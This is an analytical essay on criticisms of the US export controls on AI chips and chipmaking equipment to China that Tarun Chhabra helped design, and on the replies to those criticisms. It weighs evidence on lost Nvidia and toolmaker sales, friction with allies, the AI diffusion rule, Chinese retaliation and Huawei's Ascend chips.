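# Criticisms of the Biden-era AI chip export controls that Tarun Chhabra helped design, and the replies to them

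## How the controls were designed and who opposed them inside the government, 2021 to 2022

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. President Joe Biden's administration issued the core of these rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Tarun Chhabra helped design them. The Aspen Security Forum biography *Tarun Chhabra* lists him as coordinator for technology and national security on the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that prepares the president's foreign and defense decisions, where he served from 2021 to 2025. Critics say the rules reduced American firms' sales, strained alliances, pushed China to build its own chips and failed to hold back Chinese AI. Officials in Biden's Treasury Department raised some of these objections before the rules were issued.

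### Chips, machines and licenses

A company that builds a large AI model first trains it, repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both are mostly simple arithmetic that many processors can do at once, so developers link thousands of AI chips in a data center and use them as one machine. The machine's total capacity, or compute, depends on how many chips it has and how good each one is. The chips must also exchange data quickly enough that they don't sit idle.

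Few firms can supply the parts. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the leaders. The American firms Nvidia and AMD are among the main sellers of advanced processors, and Synopsys and Cadence, also American, lead in the software for designing them. The factories need equipment from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. TSMC does much of the manufacturing in Taiwan. A government that can command these suppliers holds a chokepoint, because a buyer who loses one of them has almost no alternative.

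The U.S. government controls exports of sensitive goods through licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of these goods, and exporters need its permission to ship them to restricted destinations. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS rejects an application unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that suppliers may not serve without a license.

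This system's weakness showed in 2019, when the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List and suppliers kept selling to it. They argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports, Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China, a business magazine. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. TSMC, which makes its chips in Taiwan with American tools, now needed US permission to sell them to Huawei. Kevin Wolf, an export control official under President Obama, objected in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that governments had previously used the rule to enforce multilateral arms controls, while the Huawei version covered items that were not sensitive. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under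 Biden, recalled that officials came to use the rule "like candy".

### From a think tank into the White House

The proposal to use these chokepoints against Chinese AI took shape largely outside government. In 2019 Jason Matheny became founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which began with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose concerns included risks from advanced AI. Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all worked there. In February 2020 Chhabra co-wrote a report urging the United States and its allies to coordinate the terms on which they sold leading AI chips to China. In April Khan argued for controlling chipmaking equipment, and in August Buchanan warned that time to restrict China's access to compute was running out. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel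 created by Congress that recommended equipment controls in its 2021 final report.

All five men joined the Biden administration, and the plan they brought was at first fairly limited. Khan's paper had proposed denying China the machines so that it would keep buying its best chips from democracies. During 2021, according to WIRED, some officials decided that this dependence was no longer enough, because a Chinese developer could still buy as many top American chips as it could pay for. These officials began seeking support for cutting off the chips as well.

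Chhabra started as the NSC's senior director for technology. According to the fullest history of the internal debate, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), McGuire led the search for chokepoints and legal tools, working with Chhabra and the NSC's economics staff. Several former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as "a key architect" who brought Commerce, Defense, Energy and State into line, and others credited his bureaucratic skill and determination. Much of this testimony comes from former colleagues, many of them anonymous. Chhabra did not have the power to impose the controls himself. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan, Biden approved it, and Estevez's bureau issued the rules. Estevez has said that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", though about how to constrain China, not whether to.

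### From two generations ahead to the largest possible lead

The plan also changed the aim of export controls. Three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had followed a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Officials knew this policy as "n minus 2", where n is the newest generation of a technology. Sullivan said the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

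Chhabra has since disputed that n minus 2 was ever the norm. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025, he pointed out that the Western allies had no such policy toward the Soviet Union when they coordinated their Cold War export controls. The policy became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival preparing to fight it. This explains why an official who saw China as such a rival would drop the policy, but not why computer chips deserved the change more than other goods. The NSC relied on a theory about AI to justify that choice.

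Researchers had found that models improve fairly predictably as developers add data and compute, a pattern they call scaling laws. The rules came out nearly two months before ChatGPT. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, host Sebastian Mallaby recalls that people inside the AI labs believed in scaling at that time, while many outside did not. The NSC team had informal contacts with the labs and adopted their view. Its members assumed AI capability would rise exponentially with compute, so a modest early restriction would open a wide gap later. Some also thought a strong AI system might help build a stronger one, which would compound the leader's advantage.

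The same theory was an argument against a fixed two-generation lead. A buyer who cannot get the newest chips can reach similar total computing power by linking more old ones and paying more for electricity. Officials assumed that China would find a way around the energy and cost constraints, in which case a two-generation lead in chips might yield very little lead in AI. But by the same reasoning, a rule that stops only the best chips is flawed from the start. The CSIS paper argues that the 2022 rules had this flaw and underestimated what large numbers of weaker chips could do.

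In public, Chhabra described more practical tests for choosing what to control. On 30 September 2022, in a conversation transcribed as Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he said it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could copy overnight or that a firm in another country would supply instead. Chipmaking equipment easily passed the first test. The administration took a risk on the second by imposing the controls a week later without the agreement of the Netherlands and Japan.

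The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the official announcement, sets out nine measures. The main ones worked as follows:

| Target | What the October 2022 controls required |
|---|---|
| AI chips | A license for chips that reached both a processing limit (4,800 on the rule's scale) and a data-exchange limit (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. |
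| Chip factories in China | A license for supplies to plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or less, or NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more. |
| Supercomputers | A license for items bound for supercomputers in China. |
| Chinese toolmakers | A license for items used to develop or make chipmaking equipment. |
| American staff | A license for US persons who support advanced chip production at certain plants in China. |
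| Goods made abroad | An extension of the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing items, supercomputer uses and 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. |

License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for factories owned by foreign multinationals case by case. Besides goods, the controls restricted American staff, including the engineers who install and maintain the machines.

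### The dispute with Treasury and Commerce

The cabinet-level committee of the NSC approved a technology strategy along these lines in the summer of 2021, and a first plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year. The government did not issue them until October 2022. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributes the delay to a dispute among agencies that agreed some controls were needed but disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon, State and Energy wanted broad restrictions. Commerce, the US Trade Representative and especially Treasury were doubtful.

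Treasury officials, with the support of Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy Wally Adeyemo, expected China to catch up in chips whatever Washington did. Until then, they argued, the United States would have leverage if China's AI industry ran on American technology, for instance in negotiations over AI. A ban would give up that leverage and give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, and China might end up nearly as capable and much less dependent. Treasury officials did not trust China, and they acknowledged its record of intellectual property theft. Their position on chip sales was close to what Khan had proposed in 2020.

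NSC officials replied that Xi Jinping's government was already working to replace American suppliers before any ban on AI chips. They argued that further sales would not stop this effort and would help the Chinese military and state hackers develop AI sooner. They also drew on research by CSET and the congressional commission, which had found that China lacked the expertise to build the necessary chipmaking equipment and would struggle to acquire it.

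Chhabra has come to defend the controls by arguing about how long China would need to replace American suppliers. Without that focus on time, it is hard to maintain both that China was bound to replace them and that doing so would be very difficult. He told ChinaTalk that there was next to no chance of stopping China's drive to make its own chips, and challenged his critics to name one sector in which continued sales had kept China dependent. He cared about the time before China succeeded because he expected AI with "transformative capabilities" within about three years. Much of the disagreement with Treasury depends on that forecast. If AI changes the balance of power soon, a few years' delay is worth a great deal, even if it leaves China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Treasury had the better argument if the large effects come late, because China will have its own chips by then.

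Biden sided with the NSC, but industry lobbying and the economic agencies' doubts made the rollout slower and more cautious, with yearly updates. The final push came in August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. One official recalled that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". The disagreement continued during the 2023 revision, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. The White House and the other agencies refused.

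Raimondo made her best-known comment on the controls in December 2024, when she told *The Wall Street Journal* that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and described export controls as speed bumps. The admission is damaging because she led the department that issued the rules, but it shows less than it seems to. She had pressed the Dutch and Japanese hard to match the American restrictions, and had publicly warned Nvidia that she would control any chip it redesigned to stay just under the limits. Calling the controls speed bumps also implies that they slow China down, and Chhabra himself claims little more than that on chipmaking.

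The record of this debate calls for some caution. The Carnegie paper relies on interviews with 33 former Biden officials and warns of possible self-aggrandizement. Its acknowledgments thank Adeyemo as well as Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan, so both camps were probably consulted. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, wrote the foreword. Five months later he became chief global affairs officer of Anthropic, the AI company where Chhabra now works (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy as Trump tensions*).

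### Military purpose or economic purpose

BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous systems and surveillance. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He told The Wire China that the Chinese military will get the AI it wants whether or not Nvidia may sell to China, so the controls' real effect is on ordinary consumer and business use. He thinks their purpose is economic competition. Nvidia has similarly argued that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than sales of airliners or pickup trucks.

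Chhabra has conceded part of this. He told ChinaTalk that in 2022 the easiest argument for people to grasp was that the chips went into computers for nuclear modeling and weapons design. He said this was true, but "not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". A weapons laboratory needs few chips by commercial standards, and a country can obtain a few chips under almost any embargo. The controls mainly targeted the development of large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

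Chhabra argues that commercial AI will reach the military anyway. He says Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public life, and that firms already selling cloud computing and cybersecurity to the state will sell it their AI models too. Sullivan makes the same argument in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that China has no meaningful separation between its military and civilian realms. If they are right, the size of China's commercial AI industry matters militarily, and Ball's distinction between commercial and military uses is much weaker. But the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any advanced industry. Chhabra accepts "some collateral impact" on civilian users and would accept more if he expected AI to become more powerful.

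The evidence supports Ball's complaint about the public rationale better than his account of the motive. The October 2022 announcement focused on weapons and repression, with little about general-purpose AI. But officials had not hidden the wider concern. Chhabra named large language models alongside weapons development at Brookings a week earlier, and Sullivan had called computing a source of economic growth as well as military modernization. Former officials interviewed by WIRED remembered different worries, including artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people across all intellectual fields), automated hacking, engineered pathogens and a supercomputer used in work on hypersonic missiles. None of these worries was about protecting American market share, but Chhabra did express that concern later. In 2025 he said one reason for the controls was to keep American hardware from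 powering Chinese data centers that compete with US companies around the world.

By then he was speaking for one of those companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese AI developers. Tighter controls would leave those developers with less compute. In July 2026 Anthropic called for stricter rules, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Two months later it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade association, in a dispute over chips (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). Nvidia has at least as plain an interest in looser controls, because it might have sold the chips that the rules keep out of China. Chhabra's job at Anthropic cannot explain how he came to his position,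 which he had set out in print by February 2020, before the company existed. But it is a reason to check his more recent claims about the results of the controls against evidence from people with less at stake.

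## Lost sales and strain with allies, from October 2022

Treasury and Commerce had worried about what the controls would cost American firms. In August 2022, before the full rules came out, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales that quarter, and its shares fell 6.5% in after-hours trading, as McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022). AMD received a similar order for its best AI chip but expected no material effect on its business.

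The three big American toolmakers told Congress and federal agencies that the restrictions were stifling their ability to compete with foreign rivals, according to The Wire China. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American etching machine may be able to buy a Japanese one, in which case the American firm loses the sale and China still gets a machine.

### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia kept selling two modified chips, the A800 and H800, to China until Washington banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then offered a weaker chip, the H20. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. By those figures, Nvidia's total revenue rose nearly fivefold, and its sales outside China rose more than fivefold.

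These figures show that the Biden-era controls did not close the Chinese market to Nvidia, but not how much more it would have sold there without them. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was $130.5 billion, so China's 13% share was about $17 billion. If China had kept its 21% share and everyone else had bought the same amount, sales there would have been about $30 billion. The $13 billion difference is a rough guess at the loss. It assumes that Chinese demand would have kept pace with an AI boom led by American cloud companies, and that Nvidia could have had the extra chips made.

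The fall in China's share also depends on how Nvidia counts. The older figures used the customer's billing address. Nvidia has since switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which may differ from the place where the chips go. The table headed *Segment Information* in its latest annual report gives these results:

| Year ending | Revenue from customers based in China | Share of total revenue |
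|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

By this count, China's share barely changed in the last two years of Biden's term and then halved. The table starts after the first controls, so it doesn't show their initial effect, but it suggests that the sharpest loss came later.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and eventually recorded $4.5 billion, for unsold stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. It also estimated that it would miss about $8 billion in H20 revenue in the following quarter. Critics who count these losses against Chhabra and his colleagues are blaming them for a decision the next administration made. But the former officials can't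 entirely distance themselves from that decision, because they told The Wire China that they would eventually have banned the H20 themselves.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the Chinese AI market would be worth about $50 billion within two or three years. The figure was a forecast of what all suppliers together might sell, though it is often quoted as the cost of the controls. Huang was also lobbying to have the controls loosened. Still, a market of that size is plausible, since Nvidia took in $25 billion from Chinese customers the previous year.

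The most recent figures are far smaller, even though Washington has allowed some sales to resume. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but has since stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Those chips made up about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, a share that excludes any other sales in China. The halt has raised doubts about the licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States had approved these sales, so its controls alone cannot explain why they stopped.

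Defenders of the controls reply that Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made. If factory capacity limits sales, a chip that does not go to China goes to another buyer, and the company loses little or nothing. Nvidia's results fit this argument. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data center processors in China, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* notes. The H20 write-off is an exception, since Nvidia had already built those chips and had no other buyer for them. The argument also applies only while chips are scarce. Once supply catches up with demand, Nvidia loses sales if it is shut out of China, and by then Chinese customers may have settled on another supplier. Nvidia denies that it has ever deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. If so, its Chinese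 sales added to its other sales rather than replacing them.

### What earlier controls cost American suppliers

The most careful estimate of the damage to American firms comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They studied what happened to US companies when the government restricted sales to one of their Chinese customers. They collected every addition of a Chinese organization to the Entity List and two related lists, then used a commercial database to find each organization's American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before each listing to three years after.

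The share-price analysis covered 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. In the 20 days after an announcement, a supplier's shares fell on average 2.5% below the level that market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average firm. Multiplying by the number of firms gives the study's best-known result, a loss of $130 billion in market value.

Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6% relative to similar firms and employment by 6.6%, while operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent them less and charged them more. Many suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would pass goods on to listed firms or be listed next. Over three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

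The study measures the effects of listing particular organizations, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and the suppliers it covers include makers of industrial machinery. It doesn't isolate the October 2022 controls, which applied to all of China and hit firms in the middle of an AI boom. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* therefore overstates the study's scope in describing it as the only prominent one to quantify the effect of the chip controls on the American semiconductor industry. The $130 billion is a short-term market reaction, and a later paper on American mutual funds, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, finds that the affected suppliers' share prices recovered. The falls in revenue and employment are better evidence of lasting harm, because the economists tracked them for several years.

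Their results also support the toolmakers' argument. Chinese firms on the lists found new suppliers at home, and the foreign companies that already sold to them earned more after the American restrictions. Companies based in countries allied with the United States gained more than other foreign suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chinese firms bought more from ASML while their American suppliers were restricted.

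### Whether lost revenue reduced research

Lost revenue matters for national security mainly because chip companies pay for research out of sales. A firm that loses its Chinese customers may invest less and eventually lose its technical lead. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the controls, models these effects under four scenarios, up to a complete ban on chip sales to China. The United States has imposed far less than a complete ban, so the results describe possible harm, not the harm so far.

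Defenders can point to firms' research spending. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares. He used transcripts of their calls with investors to identify which ones the October 2022 controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after. Spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and by 27% at the others. He ran the same test on the 2019 restrictions against Huawei and found that both groups had raised spending by about 30%. Affected firms' patent filings rose by 21%, against 12% for the others.

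Schumacher does not conclude that controls are good for innovation. The 2022 rules targeted the products that data centers wanted most, so the firms that lost Chinese sales were also those that gained most from the boom. New chipmaking subsidies arrived at about the same time. He found no executive who reported a decline in innovation, but executives have good reason to sound confident when they talk to investors. He also writes in the paper's introduction that patent filings rose faster at the firms affected in 2022, but explains in the body that patent data for that period were not yet available.

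The study is good evidence against the claim that the controls had already damaged American chip research by 2024. It cannot show whether these firms would have spent more with full access to China, and two years is a short time in an industry that plans its products many years ahead. Nvidia's growth since then makes a shortage of research money at Nvidia unlikely. The toolmakers are at greater risk because foreign rivals could take their customers.

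### Going first, then bringing in the Dutch and Japanese

The administration knew that a unilateral rule would disadvantage American toolmakers. It had been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for months, but both were reluctant. It went ahead in October 2022 because officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire the H100, which Nvidia was about to produce in volume. Estevez called the decision a "down payment" that showed the allies America had "skin in the game".

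The gamble worked, at least as diplomacy, and talks sped up once the United States had accepted losses of its own. Jake Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow the United States. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use. But he also summed up the Japanese government's reasoning as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

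Shipments continued after the agreement in principle because Japan's new rules did not take effect until July 2023 and the first Dutch ones until September. Chinese factories therefore had most of a year to buy machines that American firms could no longer supply. Even then, the three governments disagreed about which tools and Chinese companies to cover, and about servicing, where Dutch and Japanese engineers faced looser rules than American engineers did.

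In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world. Nearly every modern machine contains chips made with American technology, so the rule could in principle have governed sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron. But BIS exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that the two countries would run comparable controls. It did not exempt equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The Dutch and Japanese exemptions avoided an open breach with the two most important allies. They also let those governments decide how closely to match the American rules, so the toolmakers' complaint remained unresolved.

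In his 2025 written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra called the work with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan a watershed, but said it "did not go far enough or quickly enough to prevent stockpiling". Stockpiled chipmaking machines are more useful than stockpiled chips, because a factory can use the machines for years to make new chips. Chhabra wants the allies to match American restrictions on tools, components and servicing, and wants more of those restrictions to cover all of China instead of named factories.

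His criticism and Estevez's defense are compatible. Acting alone probably brought the allies to an agreement sooner, but the agreement still came too late to stop China from buying. If Washington had waited for a joint rule, American suppliers would have kept selling too, and Chinese buyers with advance notice would have had every reason to buy quickly. If there was a mistake, it lay more in the slowness of the later Dutch and Japanese rules, the gaps in them, and Washington's reluctance to override its allies.

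Chhabra told the senators that continued Chinese access to allied equipment was "shifting market share away from American firms", and the toolmakers agree. He concludes that the allies should tighten their controls, but a toolmaker could equally conclude that the United States should loosen its own. Chhabra's remedy would protect the security aim, but it depends on governments whose companies profit from the gap between American and allied controls. A person familiar with the American toolmakers' lobbying, however, told The Wire China that they had persuaded officials to write narrow rules and had kept "a ton of business in China", which the person thought "may actually have been a mistake".

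### The AI diffusion rule

The dispute with allies widened in January 2025, when the outgoing administration extended chip controls to most of the world. Officials feared that Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The AI diffusion rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could buy AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes still could not buy them. Every other country was capped, by default at about 50,000 advanced AI chips through 2027. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and companies that met security standards could get larger allowances.

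The ranking offended governments that considered themselves allies. The top group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland among others, although the EU is a single market. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret.

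Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Pentagon, told The Wire China that it had to balance two risks. Having more American chips in the world makes it more likely that some will reach China, but restricting them more tightly leaves more room for Chinese suppliers. In early 2025 the second risk was still some way off, because China could not make enough AI chips for itself, but the rule did diplomatic harm immediately.

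The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, supported the aim of stopping diversion to China but did not want the effort to block legitimate sales elsewhere. The rule cannot have cost Nvidia much revenue, because the ceilings never took effect. But Sullivan had promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow set of technologies, and the rule gave critics their best example of controls spreading beyond that.

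### Chinese retaliation and controls as a bargaining chip

China responded by restricting exports of materials that American industry needs. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. China is the main producer of both. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States issued new equipment controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. It suspended the ban about a year later during a trade truce.

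The timing of the December 2024 ban links it closely to the chip controls. The link is weaker for China's April 2025 restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals essential for strong magnets, because China imposed those in response to Trump's tariffs. Blaming Biden's chip policy for all of China's mineral restrictions therefore overstates the harm it caused. But the controls did help start the exchange of restrictions, which has also hurt firms that never sold chips to China.

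Mineral shortages also changed how Washington used its own controls. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip design software in retaliation for the rare earth measures, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing resumed some sales. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage. The Netherlands and Japan had accepted lost sales on security grounds, and that argument is harder to make to them once Washington has traded away a control.

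The Trump administration has nevertheless pressed allies harder than Biden's did to align their rules with America's, according to an official who served under both presidents. It has also acted on its own against companies from allied countries. In August 2025 it withdrew standing permissions that let Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea send American equipment to their plants in China, and it soon did the same to TSMC. It later gave the three companies annual approvals for 2026, which let them keep the plants running but left them dependent on Washington to renew the approvals.

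## Huawei and the charge that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, from August 2023

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without a launch event or a description of its processor. Gina Raimondo, whose department enforced the chip controls, was visiting China that week. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor on a 7-nanometer process. Washington had designed the October 2022 controls to keep Chinese factories from making such advanced logic chips.

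Critics concluded that the controls had failed to stop SMIC, and some said the controls had sped up its progress. The phone is weak evidence that they did, because SMIC already had the basic process when the rules came out. TechInsights had found a simpler 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the controls. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale", and the argument since then has mostly been about scale.

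### Making 7-nanometer chips with older machines

"7-nanometer" is the name of a manufacturing generation and no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip. A factory shines light through a patterned plate, or mask, onto a coated silicon wafer, then etches the pattern into the surface. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML makes them, and China cannot legally buy one, a restriction Chhabra credits to the first Trump administration. SMIC uses older machines with 193-nanometer light, which is too coarse to print the finest lines in one exposure.

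Engineers get around this by printing some of the lines with one mask and the lines in between with another. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips this way in 2018, so SMIC was using a known method. But every extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from a wafer than TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, against about three months for similar work at TSMC.

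Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than phone chips because AI chips are larger. In the simplest model of manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose a factory averages 0.3 fatal defects per square centimeter. About 74% of its one-square-centimeter phone processors would work, but only about 17% of its six-square-centimeter AI chips. These numbers are illustrative, and manufacturers rescue some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts. Still, a company can make enough processors to sell phones widely and struggle to make enough AI chips for a data center.

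### The Ascend chips

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend AI chips until the 2020 rule cut Huawei off, and SMIC then took over. But TSMC parts kept reaching Huawei. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese customer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei processor. Gregory Allen of CSIS later wrote that government officials had told him Huawei obtained more than two million of these dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip. The Ascend 910C combines two dies, so that stock could have supplied about a million processors before any losses in assembly. Those processors count toward China's compute, but they are evidence of poor enforcement and little evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

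The current generation depends much more on Chinese suppliers. SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR, which is mainly for inference, and Huawei reportedly aims to produce about 750,000 of them in 2026. The 950 series is Huawei's first to use memory of its own design. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. American controls keep Chinese firms from buying the latest versions from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and Huawei developed its own with the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Huawei has said little about production volumes, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

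Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 processors into one machine, which draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The extra power use is less of a handicap in China than elsewhere. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has since shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, though Huawei didn't disclose how many chips each contains.

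### The case that the ban helped Huawei

A new chipmaker has trouble winning customers from Nvidia even if its hardware is decent. Developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving to another chip means rewriting and debugging code for no immediate benefit. Without large customers, the newcomer earns little money for research and gets few reports of what breaks. An export ban solves this problem by forcing Alibaba and Tencent to buy the inferior chip, help fix its software and fund the next version. Chinese officials who want subsidies for the industry can also cite the ban to justify them. Treasury officials had predicted much of this in 2021.

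Jensen Huang has made this argument most often. He said in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and was "competing just fine". By May 2026 he put its share at zero and said the policy had "already largely backfired". David Sacks concluded that Washington should sell China good but older chips so that Nvidia could take customers from Huawei in its home market.

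Huawei's sales fit the argument. Arámburo (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, which Reuters could not verify, that the company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, and predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rose to 50%. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the autumn that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so that the model would run well on Ascend chips.

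But Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024, after two years of Biden's controls. The steepest fall came later, after the Trump administration restricted the H20 and Beijing began steering buyers to Chinese chips. Huawei's software also remains far behind. Tom's Hardware credits it with more than four million developers, which presumably includes anyone who ever signed up. In September 2026, Huawei reported 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still largely train their models on Nvidia chips, then run them on Chinese ones.

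### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese output differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabra, December 2025 | Best American chip and best Chinese chip | About 4 to 1 |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | Number of chips produced | About 100 to 1 |
| Phillips-Robins, December 2025 | Total output of American and Chinese firms, adjusted for performance | At least 20 to 1 in 2025, 50 to 1 in 2026 |
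| A separate estimate of Huawei's capacity | Huawei's AI computing capacity as a share of Nvidia's | 5.3% in 2025, 2.2% in 2027 |
| US officials, as reported | Number of Ascend chips, regardless of quality | Millions in 2026 |

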